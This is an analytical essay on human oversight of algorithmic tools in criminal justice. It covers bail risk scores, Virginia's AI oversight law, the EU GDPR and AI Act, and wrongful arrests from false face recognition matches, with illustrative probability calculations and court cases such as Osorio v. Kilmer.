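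Green sees the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false face match. The companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief said that face recognition had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation." The chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The investigation was probably horrible, and an operator can deserve blame even when the system is also at fault. According to Osorio, Kilmer left the face search out of his sworn complaint, and no flaw in the software made him do that. One useful test is whether a careful person with the same training, time and instructions would have avoided the mistake. In Reno, Jager followed his sergeant's order and his department's custom, so much of the responsibility belongs to the department.

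### Justifying a tool before using it

Green would keep human oversight but make agencies prove that it works. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification covering whether the tool is suitable and whether staff can oversee it.

To judge suitability, the agency would first check whether the use should be off limits however accurate the tool is. Green puts police face recognition in this category, but readers can reject that judgment and still accept the rest of his scheme. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far independent evidence supports the tool. A well-tested tool could largely take over a decision that follows fixed rules. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable, people alone would make it. In the mixed cases, people would decide without the tool unless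 studies showed that it improved their decisions.

The second part of the justification needs its own evidence, because a tool can be accurate in tests and still make no difference, or do harm, once officials use it. Green suggests trying the tool in simulated cases, first with members of the public and then with the officials themselves. The agency would keep monitoring it after adoption.

Bail decisions show how demanding this view is. Deciding whether to release someone involves more than predicting whether they will return to court, so under Green's proposal judges would by default decide without a risk score. A county that wanted to use one would need evidence that it improves judges' decisions. The randomised trial in Dane County would not be enough, because it found no significant effect on how often decisions turned out badly.

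Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a procedure like this for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on what they want to use, and the City Council discusses it in an open meeting before voting.

This scheme puts the burden of proof on the tool rather than on existing practice, although nobody had to show that the fifteen Social Security judges were reliable before they started deciding claims. Green points out that rejecting an algorithm does not mean leaving things as they are, because agencies can make other reforms. But agencies may never make them, and a tool that fails to meet a high standard of proof could still be better than existing practice.

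Voters may also approve a tool that treats criminal defendants badly. American due process law has long distinguished between general rules and decisions about particular people. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Colorado to raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver without giving each owner a hearing, because the public could hold the rule makers to account. Seven years earlier, in *Londoner v. Denver*, it had required a hearing for owners whom the city charged individual amounts for paving a street. The choice to buy a risk score is like the general valuation, but the score a particular defendant receives is more like the paving charge, so public approval of the tool can't replace a hearing for that defendant.

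### What happened to Virginia's bill

Few governments have adopted anything like Green's scheme, so the wording of oversight laws still matters a lot. In 2025 Virginia's lawmakers started with a fairly demanding rule for criminal justice and ended with a weak one.

Cliff Hayes, a Democratic delegate in Virginia, wanted to prevent "over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools", as Pope reported in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*. As introduced, his *House Bill No. 1642* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025) required a qualified person to review and approve a tool's output before anyone used it in a decision, and to record the output and the reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. The bill did not define "qualified". Hayes told WMRA (2025), a public radio station, that those "who are qualified today will be those same folks", so he seems to have meant the officials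 who already made these decisions.

A House committee soon removed the duty to record reasons. Its version, which the Virginia General Assembly considered in January, required only that an output not be the sole basis for a decision and that a human make the final one. Both chambers passed similar wording in *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025). The governor then proposed further changes, and the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) now provides that no such decision "shall be made without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

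The differences are easiest to see with a magistrate who follows every risk score without opening the defendant's file:

| Version | Main requirement | Has the magistrate broken the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bill as introduced | A qualified person has "reviewed and approved" the output and recorded the reasons | Yes, and blank or identical reasons would be evidence of it |
| Committee version and the text both chambers passed | The output is not the "sole basis" for the decision | Yes, but she can say that she also considered the charge |
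| Law as enacted | No decision without human "involvement" | Probably not |

All of these versions would stop software from jailing people without any official taking part. The "sole basis" wording goes further in theory, but it is hard to enforce because almost any second factor satisfies it. A magistrate who glances at the charge and then does what the score recommends has two bases for her decision, even if the charge never affects what she decides.

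The duty to record reasons would have done more, because a supervisor or defence lawyer could have compared the magistrate's reasons across fifty cases. She could still have copied a stock phrase, but they could have seen the repetition. None of the versions required anyone to show her the data behind the score, so she might have written a sincere reason for accepting a score that counted somebody else's arrest warrant.

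The enacted law has one stronger sentence, which came from the text both chambers passed. It requires the judicial officer or other person charged with a decision to make it. A defendant could argue, by analogy to *Accardi*, that a magistrate who treats a score as binding has not made the decision. He would face the same problem of proof that Accardi did.

The law also leaves defendants free to challenge the use of a "recommendation or prediction" in any way existing law permits. The text both chambers passed also covered the use of the tool itself, but the governor removed that part, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). The removal may have little practical effect, because a defendant who challenges a prediction can presumably argue that the tool behind it is unreliable. But the defendant needs to know that there was a prediction,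 and the law does not require anyone to disclose it.

The law therefore gives officials formal authority but requires very little of their agency and does nothing to give them the means to use it. It also leaves out arrests and searches, since its list of decisions begins with detention or release before trial. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1294* (2026) would have required police to name any AI they used in an investigation, describe its role in their report, and give the report to the prosecutor and the defence after an arrest. That would have helped defence lawyers, but a judge deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant would still have depended on what the officer chose to disclose. In February 2026, a House committee postponed the bill until the next session, according to VPAP's *HB1294* (2026).

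### Authority and competence in Europe

European regulators had already addressed sign-offs made without real review. The GDPR also uses the word "solely", but guidance from data protection authorities says that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant information. A clerk who can only forward the software's output, or who does not understand it, would fail this test.

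The guidance is less useful when a competent reviewer always agrees with the system. Regulators have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often, but this warning could push reviewers to override good recommendations. Suppose a tool that checks whether documents are valid makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who overrides it 100 times to prove her independence corrects at most 10 mistakes and introduces at least 90.

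The GDPR does not cover police investigations. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, places similar restrictions on automated decisions by criminal justice authorities.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole left by the word "solely." SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores for lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

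The EU court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender could not explain it without knowing how it was calculated.

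Loomis was in a similar position, because the judge who sentenced him did not know how COMPAS worked and Northpointe, which did, had no part in the sentencing decision. An American court that adopted the SCHUFA reasoning would consider how much judges relied on the score in practice, as well as who signed the sentence. It could then require the company to explain the score. The comparison has limits, because the sentencing judge also gave other reasons and the EU court did not say exactly how much reliance is "strong". The EU court was also interpreting the GDPR, so its ruling does not settle what the Law Enforcement Directive requires of police.

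### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in policing and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which is mainly about design, requires companies to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their outputs, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority and give them "the necessary support".

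These provisions cover authority and means much better than Virginia's law. A police department that gave its officers a face recognition system but expected them to accept every match would struggle to show that they had authority to reject one. "Support" could reasonably include enough time. But Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to resist automation bias, and neither article requires an agency to measure whether they do. Green made the same complaint in 2022 about the policies he surveyed, none of which required anyone to test how people and algorithms work together before adopting a tool.

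Article 14 also has a special rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check could catch a careless error, but two officers comparing the same photographs may make the same mistake, and the photographs will not show that the suspect was at work in another state. National or EU law can also exempt police from the rule on the ground that it is disproportionate.

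Article 26 would be more useful in a case like Osorio's. It forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a face search of recorded images, and requires them to document every search in the police file. It does not expressly require them to tell a judge considering a warrant about the search. Police must make the documentation available to regulators on request, and separate data protection rules govern what they tell the person concerned.

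Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The timetable is now:

- **Since February 2025**, the Act has banned some practices outright. One is predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them. Another, with exceptions, is live face recognition by police in public places. Where police may use live recognition, they may not take an adverse legal decision based solely on its output.
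- **Since August 2026**, national regulators have had the power to enforce the rules that already apply, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that in practice this depends on each country having set up its regulator.
- **From 2 December 2027**, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to the high-risk systems used in law enforcement and the courts.
- **By 2 August 2030**, public authorities must comply for older systems whose design has not changed significantly.

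A European police force already breaks the AI Act if it arrests someone solely because of a live face match, but the Act's equivalent rule for searches of recorded images does not apply until December 2027. If the force buys its search system before then and does not change the design, it may have until 2030 to comply. The data protection rules apply in the meantime.

The same amendments weakened a duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. This affects whether officials have the means to question automated decisions, as the dispute over Jager's training shows.

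Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments for the opposite reason. She thinks the rules for high-risk systems demand too much, and that the EU delayed them instead of fixing them. The delay is hard to defend on either view. If the duties are excessive, lawmakers should have changed them, and if they are necessary, people arrested before 2027 need them too.

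### Mistakes that an audit would miss

A weakness of institutional checks is that an audit can look only for the kinds of mistake the auditors think of. A magistrate noticed that the Harris County defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which a study of average accuracy would not have shown.

Some evidence also suggests that staff can catch a tool's mistakes. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a score to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Green cites this study as an exception to the general pattern. The screeners could compare the score with the caller's account and the county's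 own records, which may explain why they did better than people in laboratory experiments.

Institutions also fail to follow their own rules. Kilmer's department had a sensible policy on face searches, and on Osorio's account he ignored it.

Checks by institutions and by individual officials work best when each covers what the other can't. An institution can learn that a face search performs badly on blurred images and forbid officers to use it on them. No officer could work that out from one case, but an officer can learn that the suspect has an alibi, which no test of the software could show. One risk is that each side relies on the other. Auditors may tolerate a high error rate because officials are supposed to catch the errors, while officials may trust the tool more because it has passed an audit. An agency can detect this only if it keeps the right records.

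### Records that would show whether review works

Suppose a county's bail software recommends jail for 1,000 defendants in a year, and magistrates release 120 of them anyway. The county can say that human review changed 120 outcomes, but it does not yet know whether those releases were good decisions or how many mistakes the magistrates missed.

The county first needs to save each output, the data behind it and the magistrate's reasons. If those reasons show that in 30 of the 120 cases the software had counted a warrant that belonged to someone else or that a court had already cancelled, then review caught 30 mistakes.

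The county should also look at the 880 cases in which the magistrates agreed with the software, because a list of overrides contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A clerk checks the warrants in a random sample of 100 and finds the same fault in five. If the sample is typical, about 44 of the 880 people went to jail on a recommendation that relied on a bad warrant record, and review caught only 30 of about 74 mistakes. Because the sample is small, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 100. Even the low figure would justify repairing the warrant data, and at half an hour per file the check would take only 50 hours.

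Next, the county could ask magistrates to enter a provisional decision before they see the software's recommendation. Green reports that this kind of step can also improve decisions. Suppose the magistrates would have released 300 of the 1,000 defendants, but released only 120 after seeing the recommendations. Without the provisional decisions, the county would see that its magistrates depart from the software 12 percent of the time and might conclude that they are independent, even though the recommendations seem to have led them to jail another 180 people.

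Those 180 changes may have been correct. To find out, the county would need a randomised trial like Dane County's, in which magistrates saw the recommendation in only some cases.

The county can also check how many of the 120 people the magistrates released missed court. Suppose the software gave them an average 40 percent chance of doing so, which means the county would expect 48 to miss court. If only 24 do, and the software's predictions are generally accurate for people with similar scores, the magistrates probably knew something useful that the predictions didn't reflect. If 48 do, the magistrates did no better than if they had picked at random among people with similar scores. The county should also compare release rates by race, because magistrates may give some defendants the benefit of the doubt more readily than others.

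A court applying the *Mathews* test could use these figures to estimate the value of a human check instead of guessing. Current law would produce few such figures. Hayes's original bill would have given Virginia the written reasons, including reasons for agreeing with the software, but not the provisional decisions or the random sample. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Those logs may not show why an official agreed with the system, and many criminal cases, including Francisco Arteaga's, last much longer than six months.

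## Face recognition and the decision to arrest

Police departments rarely publish records showing how often officers check a face match before they arrest someone. Most of the evidence comes from mistaken arrests, where a lawsuit or a reporter later revealed what the officers knew and did. What those officers could reasonably have done depends on how the software works and how strong a match is as evidence.

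### What a face search returns

A police face search compares one image, called the probe, with every face in a database, while a phone's face unlock compares the user's face with one stored face. The database may hold booking photographs or pictures from social media. The search software converts each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes it, and ranks the stored faces by how close their templates are to the probe's. According to EPIC, the search usually returns a list of candidates with a score for each.

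The score is easy to misread. When police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, investigated an attempt to lure a child out of a McDonald's in 2023, they wrote in their report that the software was 93 percent confident that the suspect was Robert Dillon, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). That figure, like the 100 percent that the casino's software reported for Killinger, measures how alike two pictures look, not the chance that they show the same person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project make this point in a brief supporting Killinger, and Burt accepts it while disputing other parts of the brief.

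The chance that a candidate is the culprit also depends on whether the culprit's picture is in the database. If it isn't, the software still ranks the faces it has, and the top candidate is an innocent person who looks like the culprit. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) quotes Dillon's lawsuit, which calls all the candidates in such a case "necessarily incorrect". A minimum score can screen out weak resemblances but not a close lookalike. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but also more likely to include an innocent person with a very similar face.

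Poor images make face recognition less reliable because the software has less to measure. According to Dillon's lawsuit, an officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a screen instead of taking a copy. Investigators ran the search with those photographs, in which the man's face was partly in shadow and turned to one side.

### The chance that the top candidate is right

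Suppose police have images of the culprits in 100 separate thefts and no other leads. Half of the culprits are in the database, and the software ranks those culprits first 90 percent of the time. The top candidate is then the culprit in 45 cases and an innocent person in the other 55. That is a very useful lead, since a detective who had no suspect now has a name that is right almost half the time. But a detective who arrested every top candidate would arrest more innocent people than culprits.

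Suppose the detectives look for evidence that has nothing to do with faces, such as a card payment that puts the candidate near the shop that day. They find it for 27 of the 45 culprits (60 percent) and, by coincidence, for one or two of the 55 innocent people (3 percent). This evidence is 20 times as likely if the candidate is guilty as if the candidate is innocent. About 94 percent of the candidates for whom they find it are culprits.

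A lineup helps much less. Suppose a shop assistant who saw the thief for a few seconds is shown photographs that include the top candidate. She picks him 60 percent of the time if he is guilty, but also 40 percent of the time if he is innocent, because the software chose him for looking like the thief. In 100 such cases, she therefore picks 27 culprits and 22 innocent people. She is only 1.5 times as likely to pick him if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so her choice raises the chance that he is guilty from 45 percent to 55 percent.

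The results also depend on the share of culprits in the database, which detectives seldom know:

| Chance that the culprit is in the database | Top candidate is the culprit | After the witness picks him | After the independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent | 18 percent | 25 percent | 81 percent |
| 50 percent | 45 percent | 55 percent | 94 percent |
| 80 percent | 72 percent | 79 percent | 98 percent |

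A witness who had known the thief for years would give better evidence than this shop assistant. Witnesses who saw a stranger briefly, and officers who compare two photographs themselves, are judging the same resemblance that the software has already measured, so their agreement adds little evidence.

A detective might reply that probable cause does not require a suspect to be more likely guilty than not. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car that contained cocaine, although none had admitted owning it. The detective could argue that if a one-in-three chance of guilt can be enough, a 45 percent chance should be too.

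But the Court thought it reasonable to infer that the three men were in the drug business together, and police had found Pringle in the car with the drugs. Only his face connects a top candidate to a theft. A detective also cannot tell whether his case belongs in the table's 18 percent row or its 72 percent row. A high score from a clear image helps somewhat, but he still does not know who is missing from the database.

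### Killinger and the sergeant

In Reno, Officer Jager had much better evidence than a lineup, and it pointed away from Killinger. The casino's security director testified that about 10 percent of its face recognition alerts were false, while a former guard put the figure at up to half, according to Burt. The guard also described getting up to a dozen false alerts a day with a similarity score of 100 percent, some for people who looked nothing like the person on file.

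Even the security director's figure, which implies a 90 percent chance that an alert is correct, should have led Jager to release Killinger. Nearly every wrongly flagged customer would carry a driving licence in a name that did not match the alert. If only one banned customer in 200 would carry a genuine licence in another man's name, Killinger's licence cuts the chance that he was the banned man from 90 percent to about 4 percent.

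Jager instead tried to reconcile the licence with the match by suggesting that an employee of Nevada's motor vehicle department might have conspired to issue it. This may have been automation bias, because he questioned a government document before he questioned the software. But he had also suspected a lookalike, so he was still using some judgment of his own. In practice he lacked the authority to act on his doubt once his sergeant told him to make the arrest.

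Police needed probable cause before arresting Killinger, so the sergeant's plan to settle the question with fingerprints would have been sensible only if they could have taken the prints without an arrest. Jager testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on a face match required corroboration and that there had been none, according to Killinger's amended complaint, as quoted by Biometric Update.

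After the arrest, the city prosecutor's office could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man, so a lawyer there sent the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched body camera footage of the man who had received the trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy over the licence. The police could probably have cleared Killinger on the night of the arrest if anyone had looked for the footage. Court records show that Sheahan was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

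The casino has settled with Killinger. His lawyers have asked the judge to find the city liable without a jury trial.

### Dillon and the missing checks

Jager had minutes to decide, but the investigation that led to Dillon's arrest lasted from November 2023 to August 2024, so the police had plenty of time to check the match.

Besides the match, the police had a restaurant employee who picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup. But Dillon was in the lineup because the software had matched him, so the lineup did not corroborate the match. The rest of the evidence suggested that the culprit was someone else. The manager had described the man as a regular customer, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. On the invented figures above, the match and the lineup give a 55 percent chance that Dillon was guilty. If the manager would be 20 times less likely to say this about a culprit who lived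 that far away, the statement reduces the chance to about 6 percent.

The ACLU's amended complaint says the officer treated the match as nearly certain and skipped routine steps that would have cleared Dillon. The man in the footage had collected food that someone had ordered in advance, so the restaurant may have had a name and payment details on file. According to the lawsuit, the police never asked for them or looked through footage of earlier visits for a clearer picture or a transaction.

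Dillon also tried to clear himself when an officer phoned in 2023. He denied any involvement and described a scar that ran from his hairline to his nose. He suspected a hoax and called the police in Jacksonville, where the person who answered said the officer's call sounded like a scam. He heard nothing more until deputies came to his home. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months after the arrest, when his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the alleged crime.

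If the allegations are true, the officer had the authority and the means to test the match but did not do so. No court has yet made findings on the allegations.

### Lipps and the second department

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota, a state she had never visited. According to Wendela, in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face recognition search that returned a social media photograph of Lipps as a lead. West Fargo's police reportedly took no action against her. The lead reached a Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, who asked for an arrest warrant.

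According to Lipps's complaint, the search linked her photograph to a fake identity card that the thief had used, rather than to a confirmed image of the thief. Thieves can put someone else's picture on a fake card, so even a perfect match would show only whose face was on the card and would not prove who had entered the bank. The complaint also says that Lipps did not resemble the woman in the surveillance footage and that no bank witness had identified her.

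Fargo and Heck deny that Heck presented Lipps as positively identified or failed to investigate further. They say that other agencies ran the search and that investigators used it alongside other methods, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They concede that the department had no written policy or in-house training on face recognition. That makes it more likely that Heck lacked the means to question the match, since a detective who receives a name from another department may not know how many other candidates the software listed.

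Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting, and she spent nearly four months in a Tennessee jail awaiting extradition. A judge there could do little to help. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. Doran* (1978) that once a governor has approved an extradition, courts in the state of arrest may not reconsider a finding of probable cause by a judge in the other state. They may check that the prisoner is the person named in the papers, but that would not have helped Lipps because the papers named her.

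Officers flew her to North Dakota in late October. Her lawyer then produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors dismissed the charges. She got out on Christmas Eve. By then, she says, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

### Woodruff's lawsuit

Porcha Woodruff's case shows how hard it can be to hold an officer responsible afterwards. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested her at home for a carjacking while she was getting children ready for school. She was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail. Police had found her partly through face recognition, and the victim had picked her photograph from a lineup. The officers at her door had a chance to check whether the victim had described a pregnant woman before they took her away.

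Police admitted they had arrested the wrong woman. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy still dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer who prepared the warrant, though she called the arrest "troubling for many reasons", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Police are not liable just because the person they arrested was innocent. A warrant normally protects them unless they misled the judge, or the application was so weak that no reasonable officer would have relied on the warrant.

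### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

Osorio's case has got further so far. Kilmer, the Kentucky detective, asked Judge Meredith to decide it on the written claims alone, before either side had gathered evidence. He argued that Osorio had no valid claim and invoked qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. On November 6, 2026, Meredith rejected Kilmer's request and let Osorio add an allegation that Kilmer's sworn complaint was knowingly or recklessly false or incomplete.

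Meredith first considered whether Kilmer had misled the judge who issued the warrant. According to Diario Judicial, he found that Kilmer's complaint connected Osorio with the man at the bank only by mentioning investigative tools and stating that the photographs matched. The rest described the crime but did not help to show who had committed it. The police department had warned Kilmer in its own policy that he could not rely on AI alone.

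Meredith held that the Fourth Amendment does not let a detective delegate the assessment of probable cause to AI. This resembles the rule that officials must use their own judgment when deciding a case, although his holding concerned an arrest rather than a hearing.

Kilmer relied on *Snyder v. United States*, in which the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky held that failing to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith found *Snyder* different because nobody there alleged that the officer had misled a judge, and because the information came from an FBI file. He thought that failing to check the FBI's work was quite different from doing nothing to corroborate AI.

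The first distinction is more convincing than the second, since FBI files can be wrong too and an officer might run a face search on an FBI database. Files and face searches differ in the kind of information they provide. A file usually records a fact about a named person, such as an outstanding warrant, while a face search shows only that someone looks like the culprit.

On immunity, Kilmer argued that no earlier case had declared it unconstitutional to base probable cause on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that a plaintiff does not need a case with the same facts when the illegality is beyond dispute. He relied on two earlier rulings, one against basing probable cause on unreliable evidence and the other against obtaining an arrest through recklessly false statements.

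Meredith added that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem even without those rulings. He imagined a detective who, after a bank robbery, walks down the street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person he passes. When the toy gives a positive answer, the detective applies for a warrant and says he used "investigative tools". Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought trusting it without question was not very different in principle.

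The comparison understates the software's value, because a face search can produce a good lead when there are no suspects, while the toy's answer has nothing to do with who robbed the bank. But it does show why Kilmer's wording mattered. "Investigative tools" could describe either method, so a judge reading it could not have told how much weight the result deserved.

The harder case would be one where a detective relies on a match alone and says so in the warrant application. Meredith's reasoning suggests that the judge should refuse the warrant. But if the judge issued it, the person arrested could not claim that the detective had hidden anything, and the warrant would probably protect the detective from paying damages.

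The case is still at an early stage. Meredith said the evidence might show there is more to the story, in which case Kilmer could still get immunity. He gave Kilmer 14 days to answer the new complaint. Other courts may find the ruling persuasive, but a trial judge's decision does not bind them.

### Judges and lawyers who do not know about the search

Kilmer's omission was not unusual. In 2022, Georgia police arrested Randal Quran Reid for stealing handbags in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, and he spent six days in jail. None of the documents behind the arrest, including the warrant a judge signed, mentioned face recognition, according to The Marshall Project (2023).

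A judge who knows that police used face recognition can ask how clear the image was, how many candidates the software returned, where the suspect ranked and what else connects him with the crime. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police in a Cleveland murder case, *State v. Tolbert*, testified that their search for the man in the footage had produced "multiple photos of multiple people". But they did not tell the judge who issued the warrant to search Tolbert's home that they had used face recognition.

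The trial judge excluded what police found there, and prosecutors appealed. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) joined the ACLU in a brief supporting Tolbert. The match may well have been right, so concealing a face recognition search can also cause police to lose a good case.

Prosecutors depend on the police file too. They have a constitutional duty to give the defence evidence that favours the accused, and the U.S. Supreme Court has held that this includes evidence known only to the police. A face recognition search's list of other people who resemble the culprit could be such evidence. A prosecutor who has never heard of the search won't think to ask for the list, and may tell a grand jury that a detective identified the suspect. Meredith let Osorio claim malicious prosecution as well as false arrest, on the ground that an officer who supplies misleading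 material for the decision to prosecute takes part in that decision.

Francisco Arteaga's lawyers knew that police had used face recognition in his case but had trouble finding out how the search worked. In November 2019, a gunman robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, pistol-whipped an employee and took $8,950. Detectives sent images to a state police intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective took several stills from it and found a "possible match" with Arteaga's mugshot, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use of facial recognition technology* (2024). Two store employees then picked Arteaga from photographs.

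Trying a second database is reasonable, but each new search and each new still increases the chance of finding a lookalike as well as the culprit. To judge the match, the defence would want to know about the failed search, how the New York detective chose the stills, who else was on the list and how often the software made mistakes. Without those facts, Arteaga's lawyers could tell jurors that eyewitnesses are often wrong, but they could not explain why two witnesses might have made the same mistake.

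In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the software and how the police had used it. The ruling came more than three years after the search, and Arteaga had spent most of that time in jail. A defendant in his position has a strong reason to accept a plea bargain before receiving the information, in which case no jury hears about the match.

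Sometimes the information no longer exists or nobody can find it. A Maryland appeals court reversed the conviction of a man named Johnson because the state had disclosed the face search late. The state could not name the program used, so the court concluded that a postponement would not have made the trial fair, according to the Public Justice Center, a legal organisation that filed a brief in the case.

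### Policies that treat a match as a lead

Many police departments, like Kilmer's, have policies that treat a match only as a lead. This is the right way to treat a match, but the policies usually require "further investigation" without specifying what kind. A detective can meet that requirement by showing the top candidate's photograph to a witness, which, on the figures above, raises the chance of guilt by only ten points.

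Detroit limited arrests based on face searches after police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, at his home in front of his family in January 2020. They held him overnight, then showed him images of a thief from a shop's security camera. "No, this is not me," he said, as Jones (2026) recounts in *The Face of Criminality*. Officers could have compared him with the images before arresting him. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one.

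Under the model policy on face recognition published by Kentucky's Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, police departments should use only algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has evaluated. They should also set a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, although the policy leaves the percentage blank. These conditions are sensible, but Kilmer could not learn from accuracy in a federal test whether the man at the bank was in the database. The policy also requires departments to keep records of searches in line with the rules on evidence that favours the accused, which could have helped the defence in the Maryland case.

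A policy can also affect lawsuits. Meredith treated the Florence department's policy as a warning that Kilmer had ignored. In Fargo, Heck can argue that nobody gave him such a warning. If only officers in departments with a good policy risked liability, departments would have a reason not to write one. People can also sue the city for inadequate training, as Killinger and Lipps are doing, which partly offsets that reason.

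Under a lead-only rule, or even Detroit's stricter version, the judge may not learn that a search took place. A legislative committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. A warrant application that discloses the search should also name the evidence that does not depend on it. An officer who had no such evidence would know that the case was not ready.

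### Counting wrongful arrests

Dillon is one of 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because of a false face match, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, published in June 2026. An earlier ACLU list, in the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, starts with a New Jersey arrest in February 2019. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (September 2026) describes another arrest, of a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville whom she calls Nick. A judge later ordered the police to erase the record of his case.

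Dividing 15 by the number of searches would not give an error rate. EPIC reports more than 2,800 arrests based on face recognition between 2010 and 2016, and its use in over 8,000 cases in 2018. But nobody has a full count of later arrests, partly because police do not always disclose the search. Correct matches also attract little attention, because guilty people who plead guilty seldom sue.

The 15 wrongful arrests are only those that became public, which takes luck. Osorio and Dillon could prove that they had been at work, and Lipps had bank records from another state. Someone who was home alone at the time of the crime might be unable to show that the software was wrong, and might never learn that police had used it. If a court erases the record, as in Nick's case, even a proven mistake may be hard to find.

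If police made 10,000 arrests after face matches over the period covered by the count, the 15 known mistakes would be 0.15 percent of them. If only one mistake in 20 became public, the true number would be 300, or 3 percent. Nobody knows whether either assumption is close to the truth.

Even an accurate count of wrongful arrests would not show how often officers check a match. An officer who looks into the top candidate, finds that he was in another state at the time of the crime and moves on has followed a policy that treats matches only as leads, but that check doesn't lead to a lawsuit or a news story. To measure how common such checks are, departments would have to record the matches their officers rejected as well as the arrests they made.

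## Alerts, plate readers and patrol predictions

Unlike a detective with a face match, a patrol officer may have only seconds to decide how to respond to an alert that a stolen car is passing or that someone nearby has fired a gun. Officers need some freedom to act on unproven alerts, but courts still expect some checking.

### A cancelled warrant in Phoenix

In January 1991 Bryan Sargent, a Phoenix police officer, saw Isaac Evans driving the wrong way down a one-way street. Sargent entered Evans's name into his patrol car's computer, which showed a warrant for his arrest over a minor offence. He arrested Evans, and police then found marijuana in the car. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but it was still in the police computer.

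In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a court clerk's mistake did not require throwing out the marijuana evidence. Arizona conceded that the arrest had violated the Fourth Amendment, but the majority thought that excluding the evidence would not make clerks more careful. It also saw no sign that Sargent, the arresting officer, had acted unreasonably, and the trial judge had said that he was "bound to arrest".

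Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but added a warning, which two other justices joined. She wrote that police are entitled to the advantages of computer records but may not rely on them "blindly". She thought it would be unreasonable to trust a system that has no way of keeping its records accurate and routinely leads to false arrests, and that courts should examine such systems as closely as they examine informants. The comparison also helps the police, because one mistake by a generally reliable informant does not make an arrest unlawful.

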